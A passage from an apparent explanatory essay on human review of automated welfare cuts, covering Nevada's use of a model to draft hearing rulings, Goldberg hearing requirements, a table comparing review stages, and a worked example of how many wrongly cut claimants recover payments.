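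A mistake at this stage is also harder to correct later, because courts reviewing these rulings generally accept the referee's findings of fact. An invented fact could survive if the referee had signed it. *Goldberg* requires the decision-maker in a welfare hearing to give reasons and identify the evidence, to show that the decision rests on what happened at the hearing. Reasons that a model wrote afterwards and the referee skimmed would be weak proof of this.

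The referee could reduce the risk by recording her decision and the main facts before opening the draft. She could then use the software to help with the writing, and check any point where the draft differed from her notes. She would save less time, because she would still have to think through the case herself.

When Gizmodo reported on the project in September 2024, Nevada planned to launch it within several months. The report does not show whether referees now use the system for real rulings or how often they change its drafts.

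### Before the decision or after it

Agencies often describe checks before a payment changes and reviews after a complaint alike as human review, but the two reach different people.

| Form of review | Who gets it | When | Payment in the meantime | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official checks every proposed cut | Everyone affected | Before the cut | Continues | People whose error the official overlooks |
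| Hearing under *Goldberg* | Welfare recipients who ask for one | Before the cut | Continues | People who never see or understand the letter |
| Mandatory reconsideration in Britain | Claimants who ask for one | After the decision, with no general deadline | Usually follows the new decision | People who think that asking is pointless |
| British tribunal | Claimants who appeal after reconsideration | Often months later | Usually follows the new decision | People who give up after the first refusal |

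The number of people contesting a wrong decision can fall quickly between the later stages. Suppose an agency proposes 10,000 cuts, of which 1,000 are wrong. If it makes them all and waits for complaints, 400 of the people wrongly cut might ask for an internal review, which corrects 100 cases. If half of the other 300 then appeal and the tribunal restores payments to 120 of them, 220 people get their money back and 780 do not, although all 1,000 had the right to an internal review and an appeal.

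If officials instead spent half an hour checking each proposed cut and caught 70% of the mistakes, 700 people would keep their payments without having to do anything. The checks would take 5,000 hours. Any of the other 300 who noticed the mistake could still appeal.

If the software were more accurate, the same 5,000 hours would protect fewer people, and the agency might do more good by improving its letters or speeding up its appeals. It could also reserve the advance check for matches that had proved unreliable and for cuts that would leave someone without enough to live on, which was the court's concern in *Goldberg*.

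Keeping payments going during an appeal helps only people who feel able to accept them. An agency may be able to reclaim the money if the claimant loses, so someone already in debt may decline it. The agency could promise not to recover payments made during an honest appeal. This would cost money and might encourage a few hopeless appeals, but quick hearings would limit both problems.
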